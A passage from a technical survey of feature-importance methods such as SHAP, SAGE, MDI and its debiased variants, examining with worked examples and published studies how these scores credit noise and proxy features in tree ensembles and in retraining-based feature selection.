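The aggregate SHAP values were 1.43 for $Q$, 0.50 for $A$ and 0.40 for $B$. SHAP values that divide up a probability cannot average more than 1, so these must be in log-odds. The interventional SHAP value of $Q$ would be zero for the optimal classifier, so the 1.43 must come either from a model that relied on $Q$ or from a way of filling in missing features that preserves the dependence between them.

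SAGE values ranked the features correctly. To check whether this depends on how the software filled in missing features, we can calculate the optimal classifier's SAGE values under squared error with either method of filling them in.

| | $Q$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported SAGE values | 0.0003 | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| Optimal classifier, missing features drawn independently | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
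| Optimal classifier, missing features drawn given the known ones | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

The reported values are almost exactly those that independent drawing would give. With the other method, the proxy would get nearly half the credit and rank first. The good result also depended on the model having learned $\eta$ well, which is much easier with three discrete features and a million cases than in most applications.

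Fryer and colleagues repeated the experiment with copying error rates between 5% and 95%, and SAGE did well throughout. It did not help in their experiment where $X_1$ acts only through its interactions with $X_2$ and $X_3$:

$$Y = t_1(X_2 + X_3) + t_2 X_1(X_2 + X_3) + \text{noise}.$$

With $t_1 = 2$ and $t_2 = 2.2$, removing $X_1$ from the full model lowers the average log-likelihood by 1.25, while removing $X_2$ or $X_3$ lowers it by 1.18. Removing $X_1$ therefore reduces the likelihood most, yet $X_1$ ranks last on all three Shapley-based measures. The margin is small for the likelihood-based Shapley values (0.50 against 0.52 and 0.51) and larger for SAGE (4.6 against 5.8 and 5.9) and aggregate SHAP values (0.97 against 1.52 and 1.48).

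The failure occurs only for some parameter values. Fryer and colleagues simulated 6,561 datasets with $t_1$ and $t_2$ between −2 and 2, and found the problem for the likelihood-based scores where $t_2$ is slightly larger in magnitude than $t_1$. When the scores are computed from the formula for $Y$, this region covers about 12% of the grid. If the interaction is stronger than in this region, $X_1$ no longer ranks last.

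### Ten mechanisms with different kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues compare SAGE with other importance methods on ten data-generating mechanisms, D1 to D10. Each has 18 features; 12 are pure noise and six have a designed role. They generated seven datasets for each mechanism at sample sizes of 50, 500 and 5,000. Nine have a version with binary labels, where a known function $f(x)$ gives the log-odds.

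| Mechanism | Designed features | Which of them have zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| D1–D3 | independent, with linear, squared or product effects | none |
| D4 | pairs whose signs matter only together, as in XOR | none |
| D5 | three features, each with a noisy copy | the copies |
| D6 | six noisy measurements of hidden causes | none |
| D7 | two chains of three, where only the last feature affects the label | the first two in each chain |
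| D8 | three features, each with a near-copy, where $f$ uses the average of each pair | depends on the copying noise |
| D9 | three features with squared effects, each with a noisy copy of its square | the copies |

They measured the share of each method's total absolute importance that went to irrelevant features, under several definitions of irrelevance. The conditional null is the definition closest to zero weight. Their version of SAGE trains new models for the coalitions and measures the loss on held-out cases, so it estimates the population game, unlike the version that did well with $Q$.

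SAGE did worse than every other method on the chains in D7 because the earlier features improve coalitions that lack the last feature. MinShap, which takes a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average, assigned the earlier features zero importance.

For a continuous response and squared error, we can calculate how much credit the earlier features should get. Let the first feature in a chain have variance 1, and let each step add independent noise with variance $\tau^2$. The two zero-weight features then receive

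$$\frac{\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\tau^2}{1 + 2\tau^2}$$

of the chain's total. The share is 39% when $\tau = 1$, as in Zheng and Raskutti's chain, and approaches two thirds as the three features become more alike. Absolute correlation would give them even more, 58% when $\tau = 1$. SAGE's last place therefore probably also reflects errors in estimating the value of each coalition.

In D5, the lasso gave the irrelevant noisy copies less importance than risk-based methods such as SAGE did, because it kept the right feature from each correlated pair. Knockoffs, which compare each feature with a synthetic imitation, also gave the copies scores near zero, and separated them from the useful features more clearly as the sample grew.

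Methods that directly target the conditional null also had problems. LOCO (leave one covariate out) measures how much the loss rises when a model lacks one feature. In D3 and D4, it missed the features that matter only through interactions because the fitted tree models did not capture those interactions well. SAGE values computed from models that miss an interaction cannot reflect it either.

D8 is a poor test of the conditional null. Raskutti and colleagues classify the near-copies as conditionally irrelevant and their originals as relevant, but $f$ is the average of the two, so $\eta$ treats them symmetrically. If the copying noise is nonzero, the two features can differ, and $\eta$ depends on both. If it is zero, they are exact duplicates and both have zero weight. The copy therefore never has zero weight unless its original does too.

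The comparison also gives some methods an advantage. Integrated gradients, permutation importance and partial dependence analyse a prediction function, and Raskutti and colleagues supplied them with the true $f$, so they could not credit a feature that $f$ ignores, such as a copy in D5. SAGE and LOCO had to learn from the data. This is a sensible way to show what each method targets, but not how the methods would compare on a real dataset, where $f$ is unknown.

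The paper reports the results as colour-coded shares of importance, which do not show whether the useful features rank first. In D7 and D5, exact Shapley values for a continuous response would rank all of them first. In D7, the last feature in a chain always scores higher than the earlier ones, and the two chains have equal coefficients, so both last features rank highest. In D5, each original scores higher than every copy.

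This depends on the chains having equal coefficients. If $\tau = 1$ and one chain's coefficient is less than 67% of the other's, the zero-weight middle feature of the stronger chain outranks the last feature of the weaker chain, even though that last feature has nonzero weight.

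## Noise columns in tree ensembles

The noise columns in SD4 barely changed the score of a linear classifier. Decision trees fit chance patterns much more readily, and ranking features by a tree model's SHAP values can place a column of random numbers above a feature that $\eta$ depends on.

A decision tree divides the training cases into two groups by comparing one feature with a threshold, then divides each group again. At every step the algorithm picks the feature and threshold that make the labels within the new groups most uniform. Each final group, or leaf, predicts the share of positive labels among its training cases. A random forest averages many trees. It trains each one on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the training data with replacement, and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. Boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

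### A tree with eight training cases

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.75 when $X_1 = 1$ and 0.25 when $X_1 = 0$. We randomly assign the ID numbers 1 to 8 to eight training cases and include the ID as a feature.

| | Negative label | Positive label |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 1$ | ID 1 | IDs 2, 4, 6 |
| $X_1 = 0$ | IDs 3, 5, 7 | ID 8 |

The tree splits on $X_1$ first, because no threshold on the ID separates the labels as well. Each of the two resulting groups has one row whose label differs from the rest. An ID threshold between 1 and 2 isolates that row in the group with $X_1 = 1$, and a threshold between 7 and 8 isolates it in the other group. The finished tree fits all eight labels.

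Such a fit often happens by chance. If IDs are random, the exception in a group of four has the lowest or highest ID half the time, so a single split can isolate it, and two splits can always do so. A column of fair coin flips would isolate it only one time in eight. A column with many distinct values has more possible thresholds, and so more chances to match the labels by luck. This is called high-cardinality bias. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) notes that the bias affects SHAP values and extends to tree models other than random forests.

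To compute interventional SHAP values, we draw the values of missing features from the eight cases. The average prediction is 0.5. For the case with ID 1, learning the ID first lowers the prediction to 0, a contribution of $-0.5$. If we already know that $X_1 = 1$, the average prediction is 0.875, and learning the ID lowers it by 0.875. The SHAP value of the ID is the mean of these two contributions, $-0.69$. By symmetry, it is 0.69 for ID 8. Its magnitude is 0.06 for each of the other six cases.

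The aggregate SHAP values are 0.375 for $X_1$ and 0.219 for the ID, so the ID gets 37% of the total despite having zero weight. The scores describe the tree correctly, since its predictions change with the ID. If every leaf had to contain at least three cases, the tree would stop after its first split and the ID would score zero.

### Tree depth and leaf size

The default importance score in most random forest software is the mean decrease in impurity (MDI), which adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the label variance within groups. In the small tree, the split on $X_1$ reduces this variance by 0.0625 and the splits on the ID reduce it by 0.1875. MDI therefore ranks the ID first, while SHAP ranks it second.

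Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, prove a bound on this error. For $m$ cases, $n$ features, a maximum depth $d$ and a minimum leaf size $\ell$, the expected total MDI of all noise features is at most

$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(mn)}{\ell}$$

for some constant $C$. They assume a numerical outcome with normal noise, and continuous noise features that are independent of each other and of the relevant features. If all features have a limited number of categories, $\log(mn)$ becomes $\log n$, which fits the idea that fewer thresholds leave less room for luck. At the extreme, if every feature is noise and the tree grows until its leaves are pure, the noise features share the entire variance of the labels.

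The theorem covers only MDI, but Li and colleagues also tested SHAP in a simulation. They generated 1,000 cases with 50 independent features, where feature $j$ takes $j+1$ values. Five of the first ten features determine $\eta$, so the informative features have few distinct values and most of the noise features have many. The signal is weak. Moving one informative feature from its lowest to its highest value multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 1.5, and even the Bayes classifier would be right only about 56% of the time.

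The measure is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen informative feature scores higher than a randomly chosen noise feature. Random ranking gives 0.5. Averaged over 40 runs, SHAP had an AUC of 0.55 when leaves could contain a single case and 0.68 when they had to contain at least 100. MDI's AUC rose from 0.12 to 0.63. In a second test, with 80 real genomic measurements and shuffled noise columns, SHAP's AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

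Li and colleagues propose a correction, MDI-oob, that uses the out-of-bag rows, the cases missing from a tree's bootstrap sample. Let $f_j(x)$ be the total change in the prediction at the splits on feature $j$ as case $x$ moves down the tree. They show that MDI is the average of $f_j(x_i)\,y_i$ over the in-bag rows, the cases used to train the tree, where $y_i$ is the case's label, coded as 0 or 1. MDI-oob takes the same average over the out-of-bag rows. The chance patterns do not recur there, so the terms for a noise feature roughly cancel. MDI-oob's AUC was 0.76 with deep trees and 0.75 with shallow ones.

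A more obvious way to use the same out-of-bag rows is to measure how much each split reduces the variance of their labels, but this gave an AUC of only 0.18 with deep trees. The reduction can never be negative, so errors from different splits add up instead of cancelling.

### The passenger ID on the Titanic

In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) trained a random forest of 100 trees to predict survival on the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, with two candidate features at each split. The ID received a substantial aggregate SHAP value. It might have contained some information if the passenger list was in a meaningful order, but Loecher reports in a later paper that the ID's SHAP values barely changed when he shuffled the IDs.

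He then computed SHAP values separately for in-bag and out-of-bag rows. The ID kept a sizeable score even on the out-of-bag rows. But when he multiplied each SHAP value by the passenger's label before averaging, the spurious out-of-bag contribution disappeared.

The eight-case tree shows why. Suppose new cases get IDs from 1 to 8 at random, independently of $X_1$ and the label.

| Score | $X_1$ | ID |
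|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, training cases | 0.375 | 0.219 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, new cases | 0.375 | 0.172 |
| Mean of SHAP value times label, training cases | 0.141 | 0.109 |
| Mean of SHAP value times label, new cases | 0.094 | 0.000 |

The tree still uses the ID when it predicts new cases, so the ID's SHAP values still vary, and taking absolute values prevents them from cancelling. Using new cases helps only if we also compare the SHAP values with the labels. The ID's SHAP values average to zero here, so multiplying each by its case's label and averaging the products gives their covariance with the label. For noise on new cases, that covariance is zero. MDI-oob, which inspired Loecher's weighting, uses the same idea.

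Loecher also ran simulations with 120 cases and five features, one continuous and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of them affected the label, SHAP gave higher scores to the continuous feature and those with many categories. When only the two-category feature affected the label, with a positive label having probability 0.35 in one category and 0.65 in the other, MDI gave that feature the lowest average score of the five, while SHAP separated it from the noise features moderately well.

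In a version of the 50-feature simulation with 100 runs, SHAP separated informative features from noise with an AUC of 0.56 on in-bag rows, 0.73 on out-of-bag rows and 0.66 on both together. Using only out-of-bag rows therefore gave the best ranking, but an informative feature still ranked below an average of 12 of the 45 noise features, compared with 20 for in-bag rows and 15 for both together.

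### Shrunken SHAP

Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, offers a correction that keeps a score for each individual prediction:

1. For each training case, average the SHAP values from the trees that trained on it, and separately from the trees that did not.
2. For each feature, fit a line across all cases that predicts the out-of-bag SHAP value from the in-bag one.
3. Multiply the feature's in-bag SHAP values by the slope of that line.

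For a noise feature, a case's in-bag SHAP values largely reflect its own label. In the small tree, ID 1 gets a large negative value because that case has a negative label and the tree has a leaf built for it. Trees trained without the case lack the data point that produced that leaf, so the two sets of SHAP values are almost unrelated and the slope is near zero. For an informative feature, both sets reflect the same real pattern and the slope is much larger. Loecher illustrates the contrast by splitting a simulated dataset, training a separate forest on each part, and comparing the forests' SHAP values for the same cases. The values from the forest trained on those cases explained 91% of the variance in the other forest's values for the informative feature, and at most 5% for each of the four noise features.

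Shrinking breaks the rule that SHAP values sum to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Multiplying all the shrunken values for a case by a common factor restores it. Passenger 42's ID originally had the second-largest SHAP value, ahead of ticket class, but made only a tiny contribution after shrinking and rescaling.

Shrunken SHAP reached an AUC of 0.89 in the 50-feature simulation, so an informative feature ranked below about five noise features on average. The paper describes a sample of 2,000 rows, while the 2020 paper describes 1,000, but the two papers report identical AUCs for the methods they share, so the sample size is unclear.

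Loecher points out that high-cardinality bias is a bias only if we want to learn about the real outcome. For someone studying the forest itself, a high score for the ID is correct. He also argues that including noise often reduces accuracy only slightly but makes the explanation very misleading, so a model can have a good test score and a bad feature ranking.

### Correlated features and lost splits

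Noise columns can also rank too high because the informative features compete with one another for splits. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, using 250 cases, 100 normally distributed features and a numerical outcome. Fifty features were correlated with one another, and six of these determined the outcome. The other 50 were independent noise. The team varied the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 and compared the average rank of each group over 50 runs.

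When the signal explained 10% of the variance in the outcome and the correlation was high, TreeSHAP on average ranked the independent noise above both the six signal features and the 44 zero-weight features correlated with the signal. When the signal explained 40%, TreeSHAP ranked the signal features above the independent noise at every correlation, but by a small margin.

All of these features are continuous, so cardinality cannot explain the reversal. If several features are nearly interchangeable, splitting on one removes much of the need to split on the others. As the correlation among the signal features rises, each of them therefore gets fewer splits and each independent noise feature gets more. Agarwal and colleagues show that if the tree's structure is fixed in advance and the outcome has noise variance $\sigma^2$, each split on a feature adds exactly $\sigma^2/m$ to its expected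 MDI, whether or not the split is useful. They attribute the similar error in TreeSHAP to its use of training data.

Their own score, MDI+, starts from a proof that the MDI of a feature in one tree, divided by the variance of the outcome, is the $R^2$ of a linear regression on that feature's splits. MDI+ replaces this regression in several ways:

- It adds the original feature to the columns that represent its splits.
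- It fits a penalised model to the columns from all features, which limits the benefit of having many splits.
- It predicts each case from one feature's columns alone, with coefficients estimated without that case, and compares the predictions with the true outcomes.

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy drops when we shuffle a feature. MDI+, MDI-oob and permutation importance all ranked the signal group first and the independent noise last at every correlation and signal strength.

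The same paper gives some evidence in favour of SHAP, from a simulation in which only one of five independent features, a two-category feature, affected the outcome. With 50 to 1,000 cases, MDI was the only method that failed to identify it. The classification version was close to Loecher's, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 0.35 and 0.65. High-cardinality bias therefore does not always put noise first in a SHAP ranking, even when the signal is moderate.

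### Intervals for SHAP values

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, look for SHAP values that depend on only a few training cases. They keep each tree's splits fixed and ask how far a SHAP value could move if a few extra cases with unknown labels fell into the leaves. Adding two such cases could lower a leaf's prediction from 1 to 0.71 if the leaf held five cases, all positive, but only to 0.98 if it held 100 positive cases.

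A SHAP value is a weighted sum of leaf predictions, so its possible range is easy to calculate for a single tree. The algorithm assigns the extra cases one at a time to the leaf where each would move the SHAP value most. For forests, Zhu and colleagues use an approximation that may make the range too wide. Their pessimistic score takes the smallest absolute value in each range and averages it over cases. Noise splits often create small leaves, so this score should reduce the credit for noise more than the credit for signal.

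The researchers repeated the 50-feature simulation with 2,000 cases and two extra cases for the intervals. The table compares AUCs from the studies that used this design.

| Score | Li and colleagues, leaves of 1 or more | Li and colleagues, leaves of 100 or more | Loecher, leaves of 1 or more | Zhu and colleagues, minimum tuned from 5 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.10 | |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
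| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | | |
| Out-of-bag SHAP | | | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP | | | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Pessimistic SHAP | | | | 0.83 |

The pessimistic score improved on ordinary SHAP by only 0.01, and shrunken SHAP, the best SHAP score in Loecher's study, came last. Zhu and colleagues averaged only five runs. With five informative and 45 noise features, an average over five runs has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so these differences could easily be due to chance, although all the methods used the same data. Loecher's gap between 0.66 and 0.89 comes from 100 runs and is far too large to be explained by chance.

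Ordinary SHAP has a higher AUC in the newest study, probably because the trees have larger leaves. Li and colleagues found that larger leaves mean there is less noise for a correction to remove. Zhu and colleagues also calculate their scores on cases held back from training.

### What the corrections do to proxies

The features in the 50-feature simulation are independent, so every zero-weight feature is pure noise. A high AUC there does not show that a method can recognise a proxy. The AUC also measures only how well the method ranks features, so a user still needs a cut-off, which tests with shuffled copies of the features can provide.

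The simulation of Agarwal and colleagues includes 44 zero-weight features that are proxies because they were correlated with the signal. MDI+, MDI-oob and permutation importance removed the false credit for noise, but still ranked these proxies above the independent noise features and below the signal features.

A forest that does not overfit shows why sample splitting cannot remove this credit. The coin $X_1$ sets $\eta$ to 0.1 or 0.9, and the proxy $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time. Suppose each tree makes a single split on one randomly chosen feature, and the sample is very large. Half the trees then predict 0.9 or 0.1 from $X_1$, and the other half predict 0.74 or 0.26 from $X_2$. The aggregate SHAP values are 0.20 for $X_1$ and 0.12 for $X_2$. In-bag and out-of-bag values agree, so the slope in shrunken SHAP is 1 for both features and the proxy keeps all its credit. Weighting by the label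 does not help either, because the SHAP values of $X_2$ predict the label in new cases.

If these trees could make a second split, they would use both features and predict $\eta$ exactly, and the interventional score of $X_2$ would fall to zero. Limiting tree depth can therefore reduce the credit for noise while preserving the credit for proxies.

Even a perfect model would not solve the problem if the SHAP values are conditional. Weighting those values by the label gives the proxy's Shapley value in the population game with squared error, and that value is positive.

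In boosted models, SHAP importance also depends partly on chance. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the importance of a group of correlated features tends to concentrate on whichever one the model selected in its early splits. Two models with almost the same accuracy can therefore rank the features quite differently. If the group contains one feature with weight and several close proxies, a proxy can receive most of the importance, and its SHAP values will still predict the labels of new cases.

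## Real datasets, where the optimal classifier is unknown

On a real dataset, $\eta$ is unknown, so researchers cannot check which features it depends on. They can drop the low-scored features, retrain the classifier and compare its performance on held-out cases with that of the original. This shows whether one learning method, with the data available, does as well without those features, but not whether $\eta$ depends on them.

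### Benchmark results for negative SVEA

Tripathi and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on five datasets, first with all features and then with only those that had a negative SVEA. They report the ratio of the two test accuracies. For linear support vector machines, logistic regression and random forests, most ratios were above 0.9, and the lowest was 0.82, for the random forest on Thyroid.

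These ratios look better than they should, because a classifier that ignores every feature and always predicts the more common label is right much of the time. The last column of the table gives that classifier's accuracy, calculated from the class counts.

| Dataset | Features kept | Linear SVM, all features | Linear SVM, kept features | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 1 of 5 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
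| Pima | 1 of 8 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Magic | 1 of 10 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Heart | 3 of 13 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| IJCNN | 5 of 22 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On IJCNN the ratio is 0.99, but the linear classifier with five features does no better than the constant guess. The random forest has a ratio of 1 there because its accuracy was only 0.90 with all 22 features, which is also no better than the constant guess. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel is more informative. Its accuracy was 0.979 with all features and 0.957 with the five, so it kept about 70% of its lead over the constant guess. On Thyroid, the random forest's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.76, and it kept only about a quarter of its lead.

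The evidence is strongest for the Heart dataset, although the selected set of features changed between runs. Features 3, 12 and 13 together gave an accuracy of 0.81. Each feature alone, and each of the two pairs that Tripathi and colleagues list, gave between 0.70 and 0.77. They don't report the accuracy for the third pair, features 3 and 13.

On eight other datasets, including EEG Eye State (14 features) and Numerai (21 features), no feature had a negative SVEA, so the rule selected none. For six of the eight, Tripathi and colleagues also ran recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly drops the feature with the least influence on the classifier and uses cross-validation to choose how many to keep. It kept every feature on Phoneme and Bupa. On Haberman, Titanic and a breast cancer dataset, accuracy was the same with one feature as with all of them. The rule can therefore select no features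 whether a linear classifier benefits from all of them or needs only one.

Tripathi and colleagues also compared SVEA's feature ranking with those from recursive feature elimination and ReliefF, a method that checks whether a feature differs between similar cases with different labels. They fixed the number of features and used Friedman tests to check whether one method ranked consistently above the others across datasets. Most tests showed no significant difference, and the exceptions favoured SVEA. With so few datasets, a Friedman test can easily miss a real difference.

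Different feature sets can also perform equally well. On WDBC, a second breast cancer dataset, SVEA selected 13 features and recursive feature elimination selected 12. The two sets shared only ten features, but accuracy was 0.9385 with either, so at least some of these features can substitute for one another.

### The Titanic game

The Titanic dataset records the travel class, age group (adult or child) and sex of 2,201 people, and whether they survived. This version has no passenger ID, unlike the one in Loecher's experiment. Because it has only three features, we can work out the whole classification game from the coalition values that Tripathi and colleagues report.

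| Coalition | Hinge error removed |
|---|---|
| Class (feature 1) | 0 |
| Age group (feature 2) | 0.0056 |
| Sex (feature 3) | 0.1977 |
| Class and age group | 0.0060 |
| Any coalition that includes sex | 0.1977 |

Age group adds a little if it enters before sex and nothing afterwards. Its Shapley value is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13(0.0056) + \tfrac16(0.0060) + \tfrac16(0) + \tfrac13(0) = 0.0029.$$

The same calculation gives 0.0001 for class and 0.1948 for sex. Tripathi and colleagues print slightly different Shapley values of 0, 0.0023 and 0.1958. These sum to 0.1981 instead of 0.1977, so they cannot come from the printed coalition values, but their sum does match the passenger counts. Predicting that everyone died makes 711 mistakes, and predicting that only the women and girls survived makes 493. Hinge error is twice the error rate here, so using sex reduces it by $2 \times 218/2201 = 0.1981$.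 The printed coalition values are probably less accurate than the printed Shapley values, but both give the same ranking.

Because the features take few values, we can also estimate $\eta$ from the counts, which is rarely possible with real data. Both low-scored features, class and age group, matter. All 11 boys in second class survived, compared with 14 of the 168 men in that class. Among women and girls, 97% survived in first class but 46% in third class. Guessing the more common outcome for each combination of class, age group and sex gives 461 mistakes, 32 fewer than guessing by sex alone. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, since the survival rate for women and girls in third class is close to one half, but the difference between boys and men in second class is much too large to be.

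A linear classifier misses this because it has one weight for class. To predict that women in third class died, it would also have to lower the scores of men in third class, which would raise the hinge loss for the men who survived by more than it reduced the loss elsewhere. A linear support vector machine retrained without class and age group would perform no worse, even though $\eta$ depends on both.

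### How scientists use SHAP rankings

Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected ten studies from 2022 to 2024 that use aggregate SHAP values. One group predicted physiological age from 48 medical measurements and identified the top 20. Another studied wastewater treatment and examined the top 4 of 32 features more closely. A third predicted alcohol misuse from brain images and counted a feature as most significant if its score was at least twice the average.

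Adding columns with scores near zero lowers that last cut-off, as it does SVEA's, so a feature can become "significant" even if its own score doesn't change.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that scientists often mention feature selection as a possibility but are careful about applying it. Scientists mostly use the ranking to decide which features to interpret. This relies on the ranking much less than discarding the other features would, and the paper's ring counterexample is less of a problem for it.

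Several clinical studies from 2026 do discard features. *Utilizing machine learning and MALDI-TOF MS platform for rapid detection* followed the usual procedure. It started with 93 mass spectrometry features for detecting antibiotic-resistant *Salmonella*, removed them in order of SHAP rank, retrained, and stopped when the AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks cases rather than features, fell significantly below that of the full model. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting the risk of in-hospital death* cut a model for brain-injury patients from 17 features to 11, using a rule to stop at a significant change or a relative fall of 2%.

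Other studies choose the number of features directly. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* kept the top 100 of 1,092 features from children's hospital records. These had 76% of the total SHAP importance. The other 24%, which belonged to the discarded features, could be credit for noise, proxies or many weak signals, and the total doesn't show how much comes from each.

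### Retraining without the low-ranked features

In *A machine learning-based model for assessing community-acquired pneumonia severity*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 24 measurements from routine blood tests of 3,127 patients. For each of eight algorithms, they used SHAP rank to reduce the number of measurements. Between 9 and 14 measurements were enough to keep the AUC at 0.95. The final random forest used nine, and its AUC was also 0.95 for 2,087 patients at a second hospital.

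Twelve of the 15 discarded measurements differed significantly between mild and severe cases, so they carried information about severity. Some of the discarded measurements can be calculated from the ones that Guan and colleagues kept. The lymphocyte count is the lymphocyte percentage times the white cell count, and the mean volume of a red cell is the hematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) divided by the red cell count. Discarding these loses no information because the model can reconstruct them.

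The nine kept features contain the same kind of redundancy. They include the white cell count, the neutrophil count and the neutrophil percentage, and any one of these can be calculated from the other two, apart from rounding. Each therefore has zero weight given the rest, yet all three rank near the top.

Guan and colleagues also discarded every platelet measurement, although the platelet count is part of the label's definition. A case counts as severe if it meets one major criterion or three minor ones, and one minor criterion is a platelet count below 100,000 per cubic millimetre. For a patient who meets exactly two other minor criteria and no major one, the platelet count determines the label. $\eta$ therefore almost certainly depends on the platelet count, but such patients may be too rare for its omission to change an AUC rounded to two decimals.

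Gao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning–based model*, predicted a drug-resistant infection in 2,195 intensive-care patients. Their gradient boosting model had an AUC of 0.867 on the test set with 19 features, 0.869 with the top ten by SHAP, and 0.867 with the top five. Neither smaller model differed significantly from the full one. The top five include both the number of days with a central venous catheter and whether the patient had one. The number of days already shows whether there was a catheter, so a redundant feature ranked above 14 others that had passed an earlier selection step.

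Retraining on fewer features can also improve a model. According to *Early Type 2 diabetes risk prediction using explainable machine learning*, every classifier except a neural network did better with the top ten SHAP features than with the full set. The neural network lost 1.92 percentage points of accuracy. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/104, which suggests that the test set had 104 people and that the network made two fewer correct predictions. Gains and losses of this size are weak evidence about whether the dropped features carry signal.

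Larger drops in accuracy are more informative. *Strategic inputs* (2025) removed the lowest-ranked 20% of features, using either a Shapley-type score or permutation importance to rank them. Accuracy usually fell by a few percentage points across the classification datasets, with an average loss below 4%. Removing only noise features and retraining should not consistently lower accuracy, so at least some of the removed features probably carried signal.

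The order of removal matters too. In *WeightedSHAP* (2022), Kwon and Zou ranked the features for each prediction once by the ordinary SHAP value and once by a version that weights coalition sizes differently. On a fraud dataset, the reweighted order reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features, while the ordinary order never reached that level. They averaged over the missing features instead of retraining the model for each set, so the result concerns how well a few features reproduce the original model.

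### What unchanged performance can mean

A classifier may do equally well without a feature because the feature is pure noise or because other features contain the same information. The feature has zero weight in $\eta$ in both cases, but only a noise feature is safe to ignore if the table changes later. For example, if the hospital in the pneumonia study stopped recording lymphocyte percentages, the discarded lymphocyte count would become useful again.

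Redundancy can hide the importance of even the top-ranked feature. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) repeatedly removed the feature with the highest SHAP score and retrained the model. Performance started at 0.7318 and changed by only 0.0097 after the top feature, a rating of general health, was removed. By the logic of the retraining studies, that feature could have been discarded. At a later step, removing the top feature improved performance.

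Performance may also stay the same when $\eta$ does depend on the feature. With the screening tests from the classification game, adding a second test leaves the best accuracy at 70%, even though $\eta$ depends on both tests. It is 0.84 when both are positive and 0.5 when they disagree. The AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.78 with the second test, which is a good reason to prefer it to accuracy in retraining studies.

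Finally, the test set may be too small. On Heart, Tripathi and colleagues report the same accuracy, 0.8148, for the three features with negative SVEA and for the larger set from recursive feature elimination. That accuracy is consistent with 44 correct predictions out of 54 or 66 out of 81, which would give each accuracy a standard error of four or five percentage points. Finding "no significant difference" in a few dozen patients doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy that a doctor would care about.

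### Rankings from equally good models

If two models had both learned $\eta$ for every combination of feature values, their interventional SHAP values would be identical, so comparing rankings across models is a useful check even when $\eta$ is unknown. If the rankings differ, at least one model has not learned $\eta$ everywhere. Matching rankings are only weak evidence that both models have learned it, because two models can make the same mistake.

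Models that predict the same labels often have different SHAP values. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between such models on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the SHAP values was below 0.5. Most of these pairs combined different kinds of model, such as a tree ensemble and a linear classifier. Two models can predict the same label from quite different probabilities, so matching labels are weak evidence that both have learned $\eta$.

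Permutation importance has this problem too. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) reports it for many models with nearly the same accuracy. Across these models, the importance of two features about prior offences ranged from 0 (the least important feature in a model) to 1 (the most important).

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models on 5,964 shipments to predict whether goods travelled by air or by surface, with mean accuracies between 83.3% and 86.8%. For each pair of models, they divided the number of features in both top-five lists by the number in either list. The average was 0.44, and the lowest was 0.11, or one shared feature out of nine. Logistic regression and the smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination country, while the tree ensembles relied more on quantity, price, weight and value.

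Correlations between the full rankings looked much better, at 0.83 to 0.98, because every model gave most of the 47 features very low scores. But when Balfaqih and Arief retrained the tree ensembles on new splits of the data, the order of those low-scored features changed. The average correlation between full rankings was only 0.76 to 0.79, although the top five features stayed fairly stable. A cut-off placed among the low scores would therefore discard different features after each retraining.

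Balfaqih and Arief also replaced the top five SHAP features with their averages. This moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. They did not retrain the models, so the test shows only that each model uses its top features, and another model with similar accuracy may hardly use them.

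## Tests and modified scores for detecting uninformative features

Retraining without a feature shows only whether one learning method performs worse without it. In a statistical test of zero weight, the null hypothesis is that the label is independent of the feature given all the others. The test limits how often we reject this hypothesis when it is true. This Type I error means keeping a feature that $\eta$ does not depend on.

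No conditional independence test works for every distribution. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if the other features are continuous, a test whose Type I error never exceeds 5% also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time. The idea of the proof is to hide one feature inside another. If $X_j$ and another feature $Z$ are written as binary numbers and cut off after many digits, the digits of $X_j$ can be appended to those of $Z$. The new $Z$ is almost identical to the old one, but it contains $X_j$, so $X_j$ now has zero weight. A test that detects $X_j$ in the original data will therefore usually give a false positive in the altered data.

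Every useful test therefore needs an assumption that rules out such cases, or a different null hypothesis.

### LOCO, the generalised covariance measure and knockoffs

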